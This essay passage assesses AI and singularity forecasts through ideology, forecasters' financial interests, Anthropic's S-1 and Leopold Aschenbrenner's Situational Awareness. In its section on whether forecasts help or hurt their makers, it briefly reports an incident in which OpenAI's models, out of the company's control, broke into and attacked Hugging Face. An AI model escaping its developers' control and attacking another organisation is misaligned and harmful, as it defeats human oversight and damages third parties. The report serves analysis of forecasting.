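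Critics have traced singularity forecasts to Christianity, eugenics, capitalism and a pattern they share with Marxism. Julian Huxley appears in two of these histories, as Teilhard's friend and as a eugenicist. Even if all of these histories are accurate, the reader still has to ask whether returns to research are high enough for an intelligence explosion.

The origin of a belief does matter in two situations. One is when readers have to take somebody's word for it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set aside Kurzweil's curves and relied on surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who created the polls, and that these respondents may have absorbed their expectations from the same movement. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they did not reach their views independently.

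A belief can also help to make itself true. If enough governments and companies believe AGI is inevitable, they will race to build it first. Fisher and Severini think that if AGI does become inevitable, this will be a large part of the reason. An ideology could therefore raise the chance of the event it predicts, and a forecaster should count its popularity as one of the causes of progress. Popularity can attract the money to buy many more chips, though it can't make a hard technical problem easy.

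A study of ideology can also show which futures a forecast leaves out. Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) argues that asking whether Kurzweil is accurate misunderstands prophecy, which shows what prophets think about human beings. That is too generous to someone who publishes dates and grades his own results, but reading him this way helps show what he takes for granted. Becker asks who would decide to turn most of the matter in the universe into computers, a question Kurzweil barely considers. Gebru and Torres describe a future with many narrow, well-tested systems and no AGI. Neither is evidence about what will happen, but readers who know only Kurzweil's version might not realise that people could choose a different future.

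### Four tests for enthusiasts and sceptics

A reader can look for ideology in a text without knowing anything about the author's life:

- **What would refute it?** The text should name something that might happen and would count against the claim.
- **Do the dates move without explanation?** Kurzweil said in 2024 that brain implants were behind his schedule because of safety concerns, which is at least an explanation. With sceptics, the standard is more likely to move than the date. Vinge complained that people call AI's milestones trivial only after a machine has passed them.
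- **Is the outcome destiny?** "Impossible" deserves the same suspicion as "inevitable".
- **Does the author answer critics or diagnose them?** Doing both is fine, as long as the answer would stand up without the diagnosis.

Kurzweil does badly on the last test in his treatment of Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Smalley argued in 2003 that machines could not build things molecule by molecule in the way the engineer Eric Drexler proposed, because pushing two molecules together does not make them react as desired. Kurzweil summarised this as "We don't have X today, therefore X is impossible." This summary replaces Smalley's chemical objection with a much weaker one, so it neither answers his argument nor diagnoses it.

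In a passage of *The Singularity Is Near* that Becker quotes, Kurzweil claims that any species that invents computers will fill its surroundings with intelligence within a few centuries and then expand at the speed of light or faster. By contrast, Raw Story's *The right-wing politics of the 'Singularity'* (2018) declares that there is no evidence for the singularity and that belief in "even mildly human-like AI, requires considerable delusion".

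| Test | Kurzweil, 2005 | Raw Story, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Says what would refute it | Partly: older alien civilisations would be "hard to miss" | No |
| Keeps its date or standard fixed | No calendar date to move | Standard unclear: machines must have "mindfulness" |
| Avoids destiny or impossibility | No: it is "only a matter of a few centuries" | No: the singularity is "fantasy" |
| Answers critics | Partly | No: believers suffer from "delusion" and "manic imagination" |

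Kurzweil does better on the first test than one might expect. He concludes that humans are probably alone in the universe, so the discovery of an ancient civilisation that had computers but never spread into space would refute him. But that discovery is unlikely soon, and the absence of visible aliens is weak support for his view, because life may be rare, or civilisations may destroy themselves or not want to expand. He also expects every species that builds computers to expand, which leaves no room for one that decides against it.

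The Raw Story passage includes no test of its claim, but later events tested it. Within eight years, hundreds of millions of people were talking to AI that is at least mildly human-like. Even in 2018, "none" was an exaggeration, because a computer had already beaten the world's best Go players, decades before some experts expected it. There were good arguments for doubt at the time, such as the fact that no program could hold a sensible conversation, and they were stronger than calling believers deluded.

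Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, wrote a much better sceptical essay a decade earlier, *The Singularity Is Far*. In it he says he doesn't "pretend to know" whether human-like AI is possible. He adds that the further ahead a forecast reaches, the weaker the lack of a good counterargument is as a reason to believe it, and he applies the same rule to quantum computers, his own field. He also sees nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives to the singularity. Aaronson may have put the singularity too far away, but he gives his reasons, so readers can check which ones no longer hold.

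## Allowing for the interests of forecasters

A forecast can raise money, attract recruits and change laws years before anyone can check it. People who gain from these effects have a reason to favor some forecasts over others. This affects how much weight their word deserves as evidence, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### What forecasts do before they come true

Researchers in the sociology of expectations study forecasts as actions. In *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003), Brown and Michael argue that promises matter most before a product has proved its value, when its developers still have to keep investors interested. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers set up in 2002, observes that early hype about a field is often vastly out of proportion to the eventual results.

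The researcher first lists by date the promises people made about a technology, noting who made each one and to whom. The list includes informal promises because, as *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* points out, people anticipate the future in many ways besides official foresight studies. The researcher then traces the money and allies that followed, and finds out what the people who made the promises had to do next. The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente noticed that once funders accept a promise, it becomes a requirement, and scientists have to deliver the result or explain why they can't.

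Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, went through this cycle. Physicists in Manchester isolated it in 2004 and won a Nobel Prize in 2010, and enthusiasts suggested that it might replace silicon in computer chips. In 2013 the European Union launched a ten-year graphene programme with a budget of €1 billion. Its researchers then published a roadmap of future applications that funders could hold them to. *Evolving Patterns of Governance of and By Expectations* (Konrad and Alvial Palavicino, 2016) studies this wave of hype and treats market forecasts, roadmaps and even some scientific articles as ways of governing a field. Graphene is now used in composites and in films that cool phones. It hasn't replaced silicon, but the forecast that it might do so helped to direct a decade of European research.

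Vision assessment is a related method for advising governments. Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, and his colleagues developed it in the early 2000s. Assessors first separate a vision's factual claims from its values and identify who is promoting it. Then they assess how well current knowledge supports the claims and whose values the vision serves. Finally, they advise on how to handle the vision in public, for example by presenting it alongside rival visions.

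The German parliament's office of technology assessment, which Grunwald headed, examined visions of nanotechnology in a 2003 report. These visions included Drexler's molecular machines, which the merger of humans and machines that Kurzweil predicts also depends on. The office warned that promoting research with such visions was risky, because large promises lead to disappointment and can easily turn into fears. They had already turned into fears in 2000, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, concluded from much the same forecasts by Kurzweil and Drexler that scientists should give up some of the research.

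### Moore's law as a plan

Moore's law started as a projection. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and suggested that this could continue for ten years. In 1975 he revised the projection to a doubling every two years.

In the early 1990s, American chip companies turned the trend into a shared plan by publishing a roadmap of how small the parts of each future generation of chips should be and which problems engineers had to solve first. The roadmap later became international and continued until 2016. A chipmaker can't move to smaller parts until its suppliers have the right machines, chemicals and design software, so a common schedule allowed hundreds of firms to invest at the same time. It also gave each firm dates to beat. The 1994 edition scheduled chips with 180-nanometre features for 2001, but companies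 were selling them in 1999.

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, so Moore's law is accurate as a description. But companies spent billions of dollars to keep to that schedule, so its success is weak evidence that technology follows such curves by itself. Moore deserves the most credit as a forecaster for the first ten years, before the industry had a common plan. Kurzweil can partly answer the objection that planning sustained the trend, because his chart begins with mechanical calculators and relays, which improved without such a plan.

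Belief in a forecast also can't overcome every physical limit. In the early 2000s Intel expected its processors to reach 10 gigahertz within about a decade, but heat limited them to around 4.

The same problem will arise in scoring AI forecasts, since belief in AGI can attract the money to build it. Warnings can also prevent what they predict. If forecasts of an intelligence explosion lead governments to limit self-improving AI, the explosion may not happen even if the forecasters understood the technology perfectly. The Lifland group's November forecast allows for this by assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

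### Who gains from which forecast

| Forecaster | What they can gain | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Capital, staff, favourable laws | AI comes early and is worth a fortune |
| Kurzweil | Sales of books, talks and health products | His dates hold |
| Other authors and speakers | Attention | Dramatic claims of either kind |
| Safety groups | Donations and influence | AI comes early and is dangerous |
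| Critics with audiences | Readers who distrust the industry | AI comes late or never |

Kurzweil's interests are easy to find. Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, a newsletter by his business partner Peter Diamandis, says the two built Singularity University together, with Kurzweil as chancellor. It repeats Kurzweil's own score of 86% for his predictions and omits the lower ones. It also offers a seat at a five-hour event with him in May 2026 to anyone who buys 100 copies of Diamandis's new book. Filling all 100 seats would sell 10,000 copies, and Diamandis says he wants a bestseller. Kurzweil also co-founded a company that sold longevity supplements, which gave him a direct financial interest in forecasts of longer lives.

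Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, has far more at stake. 虎嗅网's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中AI* (2026), a Chinese profile of him, cites a September estimate by *Forbes* that he was worth $15.5 billion. But he left a job at Bloomberg in 2016 because he thought AI mattered more than anything else, and a former editor tried to talk him out of joining OpenAI. He became rich by acting on the forecast, so the fortune can't explain why he first believed it, though it could still affect how he interprets new evidence.

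Commercial interests don't explain the origin of the wider worry about superintelligence. In 2017 the writer Ted Chiang argued that Silicon Valley was projecting its own ruthless capitalism onto machines. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replies that the worry came from Bostrom in Oxford and Yudkowsky, then apparently in Chicago, and that Chalmers and Stephen Hawking endorsed it before technology tycoons did. This is a good reply about where the idea came from, but it doesn't rule out companies later making use of it.

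### Doubt as a political tool

Sceptics can have ulterior motives too, as Seth Baum argued in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018). He calls scepticism politicised when someone voices it in public for a purpose other than improving understanding of the subject.

Baum's main example is the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s insisted that the science on cancer was unresolved and that governments therefore had no reason to regulate cigarettes. He thinks AI companies could do the same if rules on superintelligence threatened their profits. They wouldn't need to invent the doubt, because many experts already had honest doubts, and disputes about an unprecedented technology are hard to settle.

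AI researchers can also express doubt about a singularity to protect their field. Britain cut its funding for AI after a critical report in 1973, and some researchers who remember such cuts would rather not be associated with grand forecasts that might disappoint people again.

In 2018, Baum found only hints that company leaders were expressing scepticism to protect profits. He mentioned Eric Schmidt and Mark Zuckerberg as sceptics, but didn't show that either had this motive. Of 45 AGI projects in a survey he cites, only two dismissed concerns about the risks.

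Since then, the leading AI companies have mostly not followed the tobacco industry's example. By 2025 Schmidt was predicting rapid progress. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and his counterparts at DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI joined him, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* (2026). Baum's argument may apply better to firms that sell AI products and would face new rules but gain nothing from talk of superintelligence. His own institute has the opposite interest, because it studies catastrophic risks and needs people to take them seriously.

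### Does the forecaster pay a price?

People who lose something by acting on a forecast probably believe it. In 2024 Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Kurzweil has at times taken around 250 supplement pills a day, so he seems to believe in longevity escape velocity even though he has made money from the idea. His bet with Kapor is a weaker sign of belief, since $20,000 is a small sum for him.

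When forecasters act against their own interests, this supports their forecast only if the action relates to it. After Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using them, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The refusal is good evidence that the company takes some dangers seriously, but it is not evidence about when superintelligence will arrive.

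Anthropic's spending plans are more relevant. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Tsai, 2026, *Anthropic S-1*), so the commitments equal almost 12 years of revenue at that rate. A company that privately expected AI to stall would be reckless to sign such contracts. But fast growth in ordinary sales could pay for them without a singularity, and outside investors would bear much of the loss if the growth didn't come.

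A reader can also ask whether a forecast helps or hurts the person making it. During 2025, the AI Futures Project changed its forecast to later dates, which made its warnings seem less urgent and gave critics an easy target. That is a reason to trust its subsequent move to earlier dates. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions that some people called the break-in at Hugging Face a marketing stunt. The break-in did advertise the power of OpenAI's models, but it also showed that the company had lost control of them and that they had attacked another firm. Few customers would find that reassuring, so the marketing explanation is unlikely.

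### Anthropic's speeches and its securities filing

A company that sells shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, called an S-1. Investors can sue if the statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out an important fact, and they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. This gives companies a reason to be more careful in a filing than in a speech.

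Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft S-1. Later that week it urged an industry-wide pause in AI development, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 17 October Clark told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok, "The singularity is here." He published the speech in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). The S-1 became public nine days later.

| Subject | In public | In the filing |
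|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI | There is "convincing evidence" that the singularity has begun | The company may notice a significant acceleration only after it has happened |
| Self-improvement | AI companies should find a coordinated way to pause | AI that improves AI is the core of the business plan |
| Danger | Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25% | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
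| Medicine | AI-driven science will "make us all healthier" | AI will greatly speed up medicine, "potentially" curing cancer and Alzheimer's disease |

The first row shows the largest difference in tone. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the warning about a late discovery from the filing's section on risks. Both statements can be true, because Clark's singularity includes progress across science, while the warning concerns Anthropic's own pace of development. But Clark expressed certainty to an audience of economists, while the company was careful in a document for readers who could sue it. In the filing, the company also warned that it might soon reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, so Clark's speech had some basis.

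Clark spoke even more loosely the day before the speech. *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that he referred to "the literal superintelligence I work on at my day job". METR had just found that Anthropic's AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of model training. Readers should treat the phrase as a joke about regulation that also flattered the product.

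Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to do AI research, and he concludes that it will not slow down alone. This position is consistent with asking everyone to pause together, if Anthropic thinks that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone else. It also means that Anthropic gives up nothing by making the request until its rivals agree.

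Readers disagree about whether Anthropic's IPO filing exaggerates the danger or plays it down. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls the warnings the wildest in the history of share offerings and reports that the risk section runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays the danger down quite a lot and treats existential risk only briefly. Mills is comparing the filing with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz is comparing it with what Anthropic says elsewhere.

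Even with legal liability, some statements in a filing are more reliable than others. Investors sue over risks that a company left out, and hardly ever over risks that it listed unnecessarily, so a long list is weak evidence of what its managers expect. A company can also include hopeful forecasts with less legal risk by stating them as opinions, because American courts treat sincere opinions more leniently than statements of fact. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the claim about medicine, which begins with "we believe". The filing is therefore most useful for facts such as revenue and contracts, and for spotting confident public claims that the company words more vaguely there.

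Comparing a speaker's forecasts over time also helps. On Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*, recorded in 2025, Clark expected economic growth of 3 to 5% a year. In Bangkok he said that US output could rise from a little over $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, according to 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026). That would take growth of roughly 9 or 10% a year. Between the two forecasts, AI improved a great deal and Anthropic prepared to sell shares, and either could explain the change. The projection comes from the company's internal model and assumes that the technology keeps advancing, so outsiders would need to see the model to tell how much of the increase comes from evidence.

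### Altman's call for limits

On the podcast released on 6 December 2026, Altman said "we are going to need limits about how fast and how far" AI that improves itself can go. He also wanted governments to limit how intelligent models become relative to people, so that people can still understand them. Sanders quotes him as saying that this was hard to accept for a "natural-born tech accelerationist".

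The simplest reading of Altman's call for limits is that he means it. The limits would hold back OpenAI, among other companies, and he said he was not very confident that full self-improvement would go well for people. The day before his call, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that their models had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, which would worry almost anyone. Altman had already joined the appeal for a slowdown in September, so the call was not a sudden change of mind.

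A more suspicious reading is that Altman wants rules that protect OpenAI from competition. A licence that only rich companies can afford would do that by keeping smaller rivals out, but a ceiling on intelligence would let them catch up while OpenAI was held at the limit. Altman's description sounds more like a ceiling, which counts somewhat against this reading.

Altman's warning that OpenAI's models may soon be too clever for people to understand is also good advertising, because it gives investors reason to think the models are very valuable. In the same interview he predicted nanobots, space elevators and the end of the common cold. The restriction he called for places little burden on OpenAI for now, because it binds nobody until governments act. He ranked it above one that OpenAI could adopt immediately, which is to let everyone use new models before the company uses them for automated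 research.

All of these motives could be present at once. Better evidence would be OpenAI supporting a particular law with a measurable limit and an outside inspector, or restricting its own automated research before any law required it. None of this would help much with judging dates. Altman gave no deadline for self-improvement and said he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029.

### How much to discount

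A forecaster's motive suggests the direction of a bias but not its size. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion has begun, and a company leader then announces that it has. If the leader would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the announcement is 1.5 times as likely if it is true, and the reader's estimate should rise to 27%. Now suppose the same news comes from someone it hurts, who would announce it 30% of the time when it was true and 5% of the time when it was false. This announcement is 6 times as likely if it is true, and the estimate should rise to 60%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why readers should give a self-interested claim less weight. They shouldn't treat it as evidence for the opposite, as people do when they conclude that AI must be stalling because executives say it isn't.

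The size of the bias has to be estimated from past forecasts. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic on the whole, and his rule was to multiply their timelines by one to three. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026) lists four forecasts that Clark made in May, which make a convenient test.

| Clark's forecast | Date as stated | Date if it takes three times as long |
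|---|---|---|
| A Nobel-level breakthrough by people and AI together | May 2027 | May 2029 |
| AI-led companies with millions in revenue | November 2027 | November 2030 |
| Two-legged robots helping workers | May 2028 | May 2032 |
| AI that could develop its own successors | End of 2028 | Early 2034 |

The first forecast may need no discount. The proofs of late 2026 are breakthroughs of about Nobel Prize importance, although there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics. The robot forecast may need the largest discount, because forecasters have usually done worse on physical things than on software. The last row applies a rule that Todd derived from forecasts of about six months to a forecast of two and a half years, so it gives only a rough idea.

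A reader who applies such a multiplier should not discount the forecast further because the speaker is rich. The leaders whom Todd scored were also raising money, so their record already reflects that incentive. A further discount makes sense only if the incentive has grown since then, as Clark's did when Anthropic prepared its share sale.

People with little to gain can also be badly wrong. Superforecasters underestimated AI even though they had no shares to sell. So did the AI researchers who thought AI was decades from solving a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, and most of them had no audience to please. Looking for hidden motives would not have revealed these errors.

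## The whole procedure applied to one forecast: Situational Awareness

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had fired that April, published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*. He forecast AGI by 2027, an intelligence explosion soon after, and a US government project to take charge of it. He also argued that the United States had to reach superintelligence before China, and he founded a hedge fund that bets on the growth of AI. Judging his forecast therefore takes every step of the procedure, from rebuilding the numbers to allowing for his interests.

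### Claims that someone could score

In the essay's opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner calls it "strikingly plausible" that models will do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. Later he writes "We are on course for AGI by 2027" and says such systems could automate basically every job that people can do remotely. These are different forecasts, because a model could be an excellent research engineer and still be bad at calming an angry client. He gives no probability for either, but the deadline is clear because he counts progress through the end of 2027.

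*II. From AGI to Superintelligence* predicts that automated researchers will fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Allowing for some delays, it forecasts this tenfold speed-up by 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade.

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to build a national AI platform for science, and his order compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. A generous scorer might count that as "some form" of government project, but Aschenbrenner seems to have meant something much larger, which *Summary of Situational Awareness* describes as nationalising AGI research.

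Stricter versions of the three claims would be:

- By 31 December 2027, at least one AI company could replace all its researchers and engineers with AI and develop its next model no more slowly.
- By 31 December 2028, one company will have cut the computing power needed for a given performance 100,000-fold within twelve months.
- By 31 December 2028, the US government will own or command the organisation that builds the country's most capable AI.

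The deadline for a fourth claim has already passed. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) lists his prediction that "key AGI breakthroughs" would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026. Public evidence can't settle whether this happened, because the victims of a successful theft may not know about it.

### Counting the tenfold gains

Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to a preschooler, and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. He counts the tenfold gains in "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) between the two models, then estimates how many more will come by the end of 2027. He treats "unhobbling", which means removing limits on how people can use a model, as a separate source of progress.

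| Source of progress | Tenfold gains, 2019–2023 | Tenfold gains, 2023–2027 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 | Epoch AI's estimates for past models, then expected spending |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | Measured for image recognition, inferred for language models |
| Unhobbling | No figure | No figure | Judgment |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 | |

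He had good measurements only for past computing power, and even there the estimates for GPT-4 differ by a factor of five. For algorithms, researchers had compared image-recognition programs from 2012 and 2021 and found that the computing needed for the same performance fell about threefold a year, or half an order of magnitude. Estimates for language models were similar but less certain, because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods.

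Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling the hardest part to quantify. It includes letting a model work through a problem in steps, giving it tools, and having one model criticise another's plan. He cites METR's finding that better training and tools raised one GPT-4 base model's success rate on agent tasks from 5% to nearly 40%. Such gains are real, but researchers measure them on different tests, so nobody can simply add them to the total. The best guess of five therefore leaves out unhobbling, although he relies on it to turn chatbots into something like remote workers.

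Two sources that each add half an order of magnitude a year give four orders of magnitude in four years. Situational Awareness gets five by using its higher figure for computing power. The difference matters less than it might, because GPT-4 came out in March 2023, almost five years before the end of 2027.

The table below halves each factor in turn. The last column assumes that progress continues at the same rate after 2027.

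| Case | Computing power | Algorithms | Total by the end of 2027 | When the total reaches 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's best guess | 3 | 2 | 5 (100,000-fold) | End of 2027 |
| Algorithms halved | 3 | 1 | 4 (10,000-fold) | Early 2029 |
| Computing power halved | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 (about 3,000-fold) | Early 2030 |
| Both halved | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 (about 300-fold) | Late 2032 |

A large error in either factor delays the milestone by only one or two years. Aschenbrenner also warns that progress could stop altogether because companies were running out of internet text to train on. He guessed that they would find a way round the shortage, and so far they have, partly by letting models learn from their own attempts at problems. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the 2027 date rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

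### The curve and the mechanism

Tenfold gains in effective compute can be counted, at least roughly, but "preschooler" and "high-school student" are only analogies for a model's ability. Nothing guarantees that another gain of the same size leads to an expert researcher. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you* offers a more usable scale. It estimates, with big error bars, that each tenfold gain raises a model's test results by about one standard deviation of human performance. Five tenfold gains would lift a model from the human average to about one person in 3.5 million, and four would lift it to one in 30,000. Either would be an astonishing exam result, but exams are weak evidence of the ability to do research that takes months. Aschenbrenner expects growth to slow after the early 2030s, when spending can't keep multiplying, and says that if AGI hasn't come by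 then it may be a long way off. This concession makes his forecast easier to test.

He imagines 100 million automated researchers, roughly a million times a company's present research effort, but expects only a tenfold speed-up because they would share a limited number of chips. Suppose the tenfold figure is right and the AI workforce then grows in step with software efficiency. In the growth model used earlier, five tenfold gains would take about ten months if r, the returns to research, is 1.25, one year if r is 1, and three years if r is 0.5. The starting speed-up therefore matters more than r. His main support for it is that he finds a smaller one hard to imagine. His friend James Bradbury asked why, if extra effort helps so much, tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to the leading companies' progress. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled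 is the closest thing to a measurement.

### What the scorecards found

A quantitative audit published in June 2025 found that progress, counted in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), had roughly kept the forecast pace. xAI's Grok 3 had used more computing power than the trend predicted, while recent OpenAI and Anthropic models had used less. Investment and electricity use were close to the forecast, but the largest known training clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 chips instead of about 300,000. The audit estimated that algorithms improved by 0.2 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, which over four years means anything from a sixfold to a 1,600-fold improvement. That range is so wide that it could hardly have contradicted the forecast.

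The March evaluation *How did Leo do* (2026) called revenue his clearest miss. Anthropic's Claude did the substantive analysis, with two rounds of criticism from Google's Gemini. The evaluation at first included little about competition with China, but its author added a section after a commenter pointed out that the topic was central to *Situational Awareness*.

Another commenter there built a scorecard for eight of the predictions. At the two-year mark, it listed three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The scorecard relied on the June 2025 audit for the pace of scaling, so it is not independent of the audit on that point.

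| Prediction | Two-year scorecard | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | On track | True on most tests, uneven at work |
| Computing power and algorithms each improve about threefold a year | On track | On track, but algorithms are hard to check |
| AI spending heads toward $1 trillion | On track | On track, with investors less patient |
| Open-source AI fades | Wrong | Wrong |
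| AGI by 2027 | Open | Open, and more likely than before |
| Government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open | Open |
| Intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 | Too early | Too early, but research has sped up |
| Superintelligence and decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early | Too early |

The biggest change since then concerns AGI, which the scorecard left open partly because nobody had shown AI doing research from start to finish. AI has since proved famous theorems, and Lifland and colleagues now expect that an AI will be able to replace a company's researchers in 2027. But they rely heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic, where AI still needed people for the most important parts of model training. Roughly even odds seem fair for the narrower claim about AI research.

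The verdict on revenue has also changed. Aschenbrenner predicted an annual revenue rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and in March the highest figure in *How did Leo do* was $60 billion. By Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in July. If the prediction was for one company, it still failed, but the trend behind it was close. Revenue of $2 billion in February 2024, doubling every six months, would reach $64 billion in August 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September.

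The grade for Aschenbrenner's claim that open-source AI would fade depends on how one reads it. The best models are still proprietary, as he expected, but *How did Leo do* includes an estimate that Chinese models anyone can download are only three to six months behind, so it is hard to say that open-source AI is fading.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* calls his counting method unusually well calibrated and points to a success that the scorecard's eight grades don't show. In June 2024 he suggested that models could tackle hard problems by thinking for far longer before answering. OpenAI released its first such model that September. He had left the company only five months earlier and may have known about the work, so his success may reflect inside knowledge more than skill at extrapolation.

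### Must the United States win a race with China?

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that in the race to build it "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The chapter opens with Winston Churchill's line "The story of the human race is War."

Evidence could bear on whether superintelligence would let one country dominate the others, whether China is racing to build it, and whether anyone could keep a lead. Whether an American victory would be worth the extra danger of building superintelligence in a hurry is a value judgment, and someone could accept all his factual claims and still prefer a treaty.

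His critics also dispute the facts. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* compares his "decisive" advantage with Bostrom's stricter term, "decisive strategic advantage", which means enough power to achieve complete world domination. A country could have a large military lead and still fall well short of that. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* considers it unlikely that either country will keep a big enough lead for long. The failed prediction about open-source AI supports this view, because locking down American laboratories achieves little if similar models are free to download a few months later.

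AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give America a decisive advantage, but draws the opposite conclusion from Aschenbrenner's. It argues that China would rationally see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might act before the project was finished. The article also warns that a race makes losing control of the AI more likely and could damage the democracy it was supposed to defend. Aschenbrenner could reply that China might race anyway, so the dispute depends partly on whether a verifiable agreement is possible.

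The evidence for a race is mixed. One commenter on *How did Leo do* sees no sign of one and says Chinese laboratories mostly train their models on the outputs of others. Another thinks Chinese companies have become much more competitive since 2024, but notes that their funding is small by American standards and that the Chinese government has discouraged imports of Nvidia's chips. These observations would not necessarily change Aschenbrenner's mind, because he expects both governments to "wake up" within a few years. That expectation partly shields his claim from contrary evidence, which is one of the signs of ideology, but the claim can still be tested once those years have passed.

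He also wrote that perhaps a few hundred people in the world had "situational awareness", which makes it easy to dismiss anyone who disagrees as uninformed. He handles disagreement much better in his chapters on technology, where he lists the main bottlenecks, explains why each might slow an intelligence explosion, and answers them one by one.

The belief in a race could also help start one. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Chinese officials who read that recommendation would have had a new reason to begin a programme of their own.

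### The Situational Awareness fund

Aschenbrenner's company existed before his essay, although Goldman (2025), in a profile for Fortune, describes the fund as having grown out of it. *Situational Awareness LP* (2026), a reconstruction from public records, dates the company's legal creation to 6 May 2024, about a month before the essay, and its first sale to investors to 1 November. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* also reports that Aschenbrenner launched the company and the essay together. He therefore had a financial interest in the forecast when he published it, though he mentions the company on his website.

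The fund's reported holdings of US-listed securities rose from $255 million at the end of 2024 to $5.5 billion a year later, and by March 2026 it managed $9.3 billion in total. At the end of 2025, its largest public positions were in CoreWeave (which rents out computing power), Bloom Energy (which makes fuel cells) and Intel. It also owned shares in bitcoin miners, whose sites have large electricity connections. Fortune (2026) interpreted these holdings as a bet that electricity and computing power would be the real bottlenecks in AI.

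*Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) reports put options on $8.46 billion of chip shares, which would pay off if the shares fell, so the holdings were not simply a bet on enthusiasm for AI. The sum at risk was much smaller, and the options may have been insurance for other positions. Aschenbrenner's politics fitted the rest of the portfolio fairly well, since a government project would also need power and data centres.

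Aschenbrenner's fund reported a 439% return for the first half of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. AI stocks then fell in July, the banks demanded more collateral, and he had to sell most of his public holdings at a discount to Citadel, a rival investment firm. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reports that the fund shrank from $45 billion to about $10 billion and lost 67% in a month, but was still up 80% for the year. Aschenbrenner had reportedly borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. With three borrowed dollars, a 25% fall in the holdings wipes out the capital, even if AGI arrives when he predicted.

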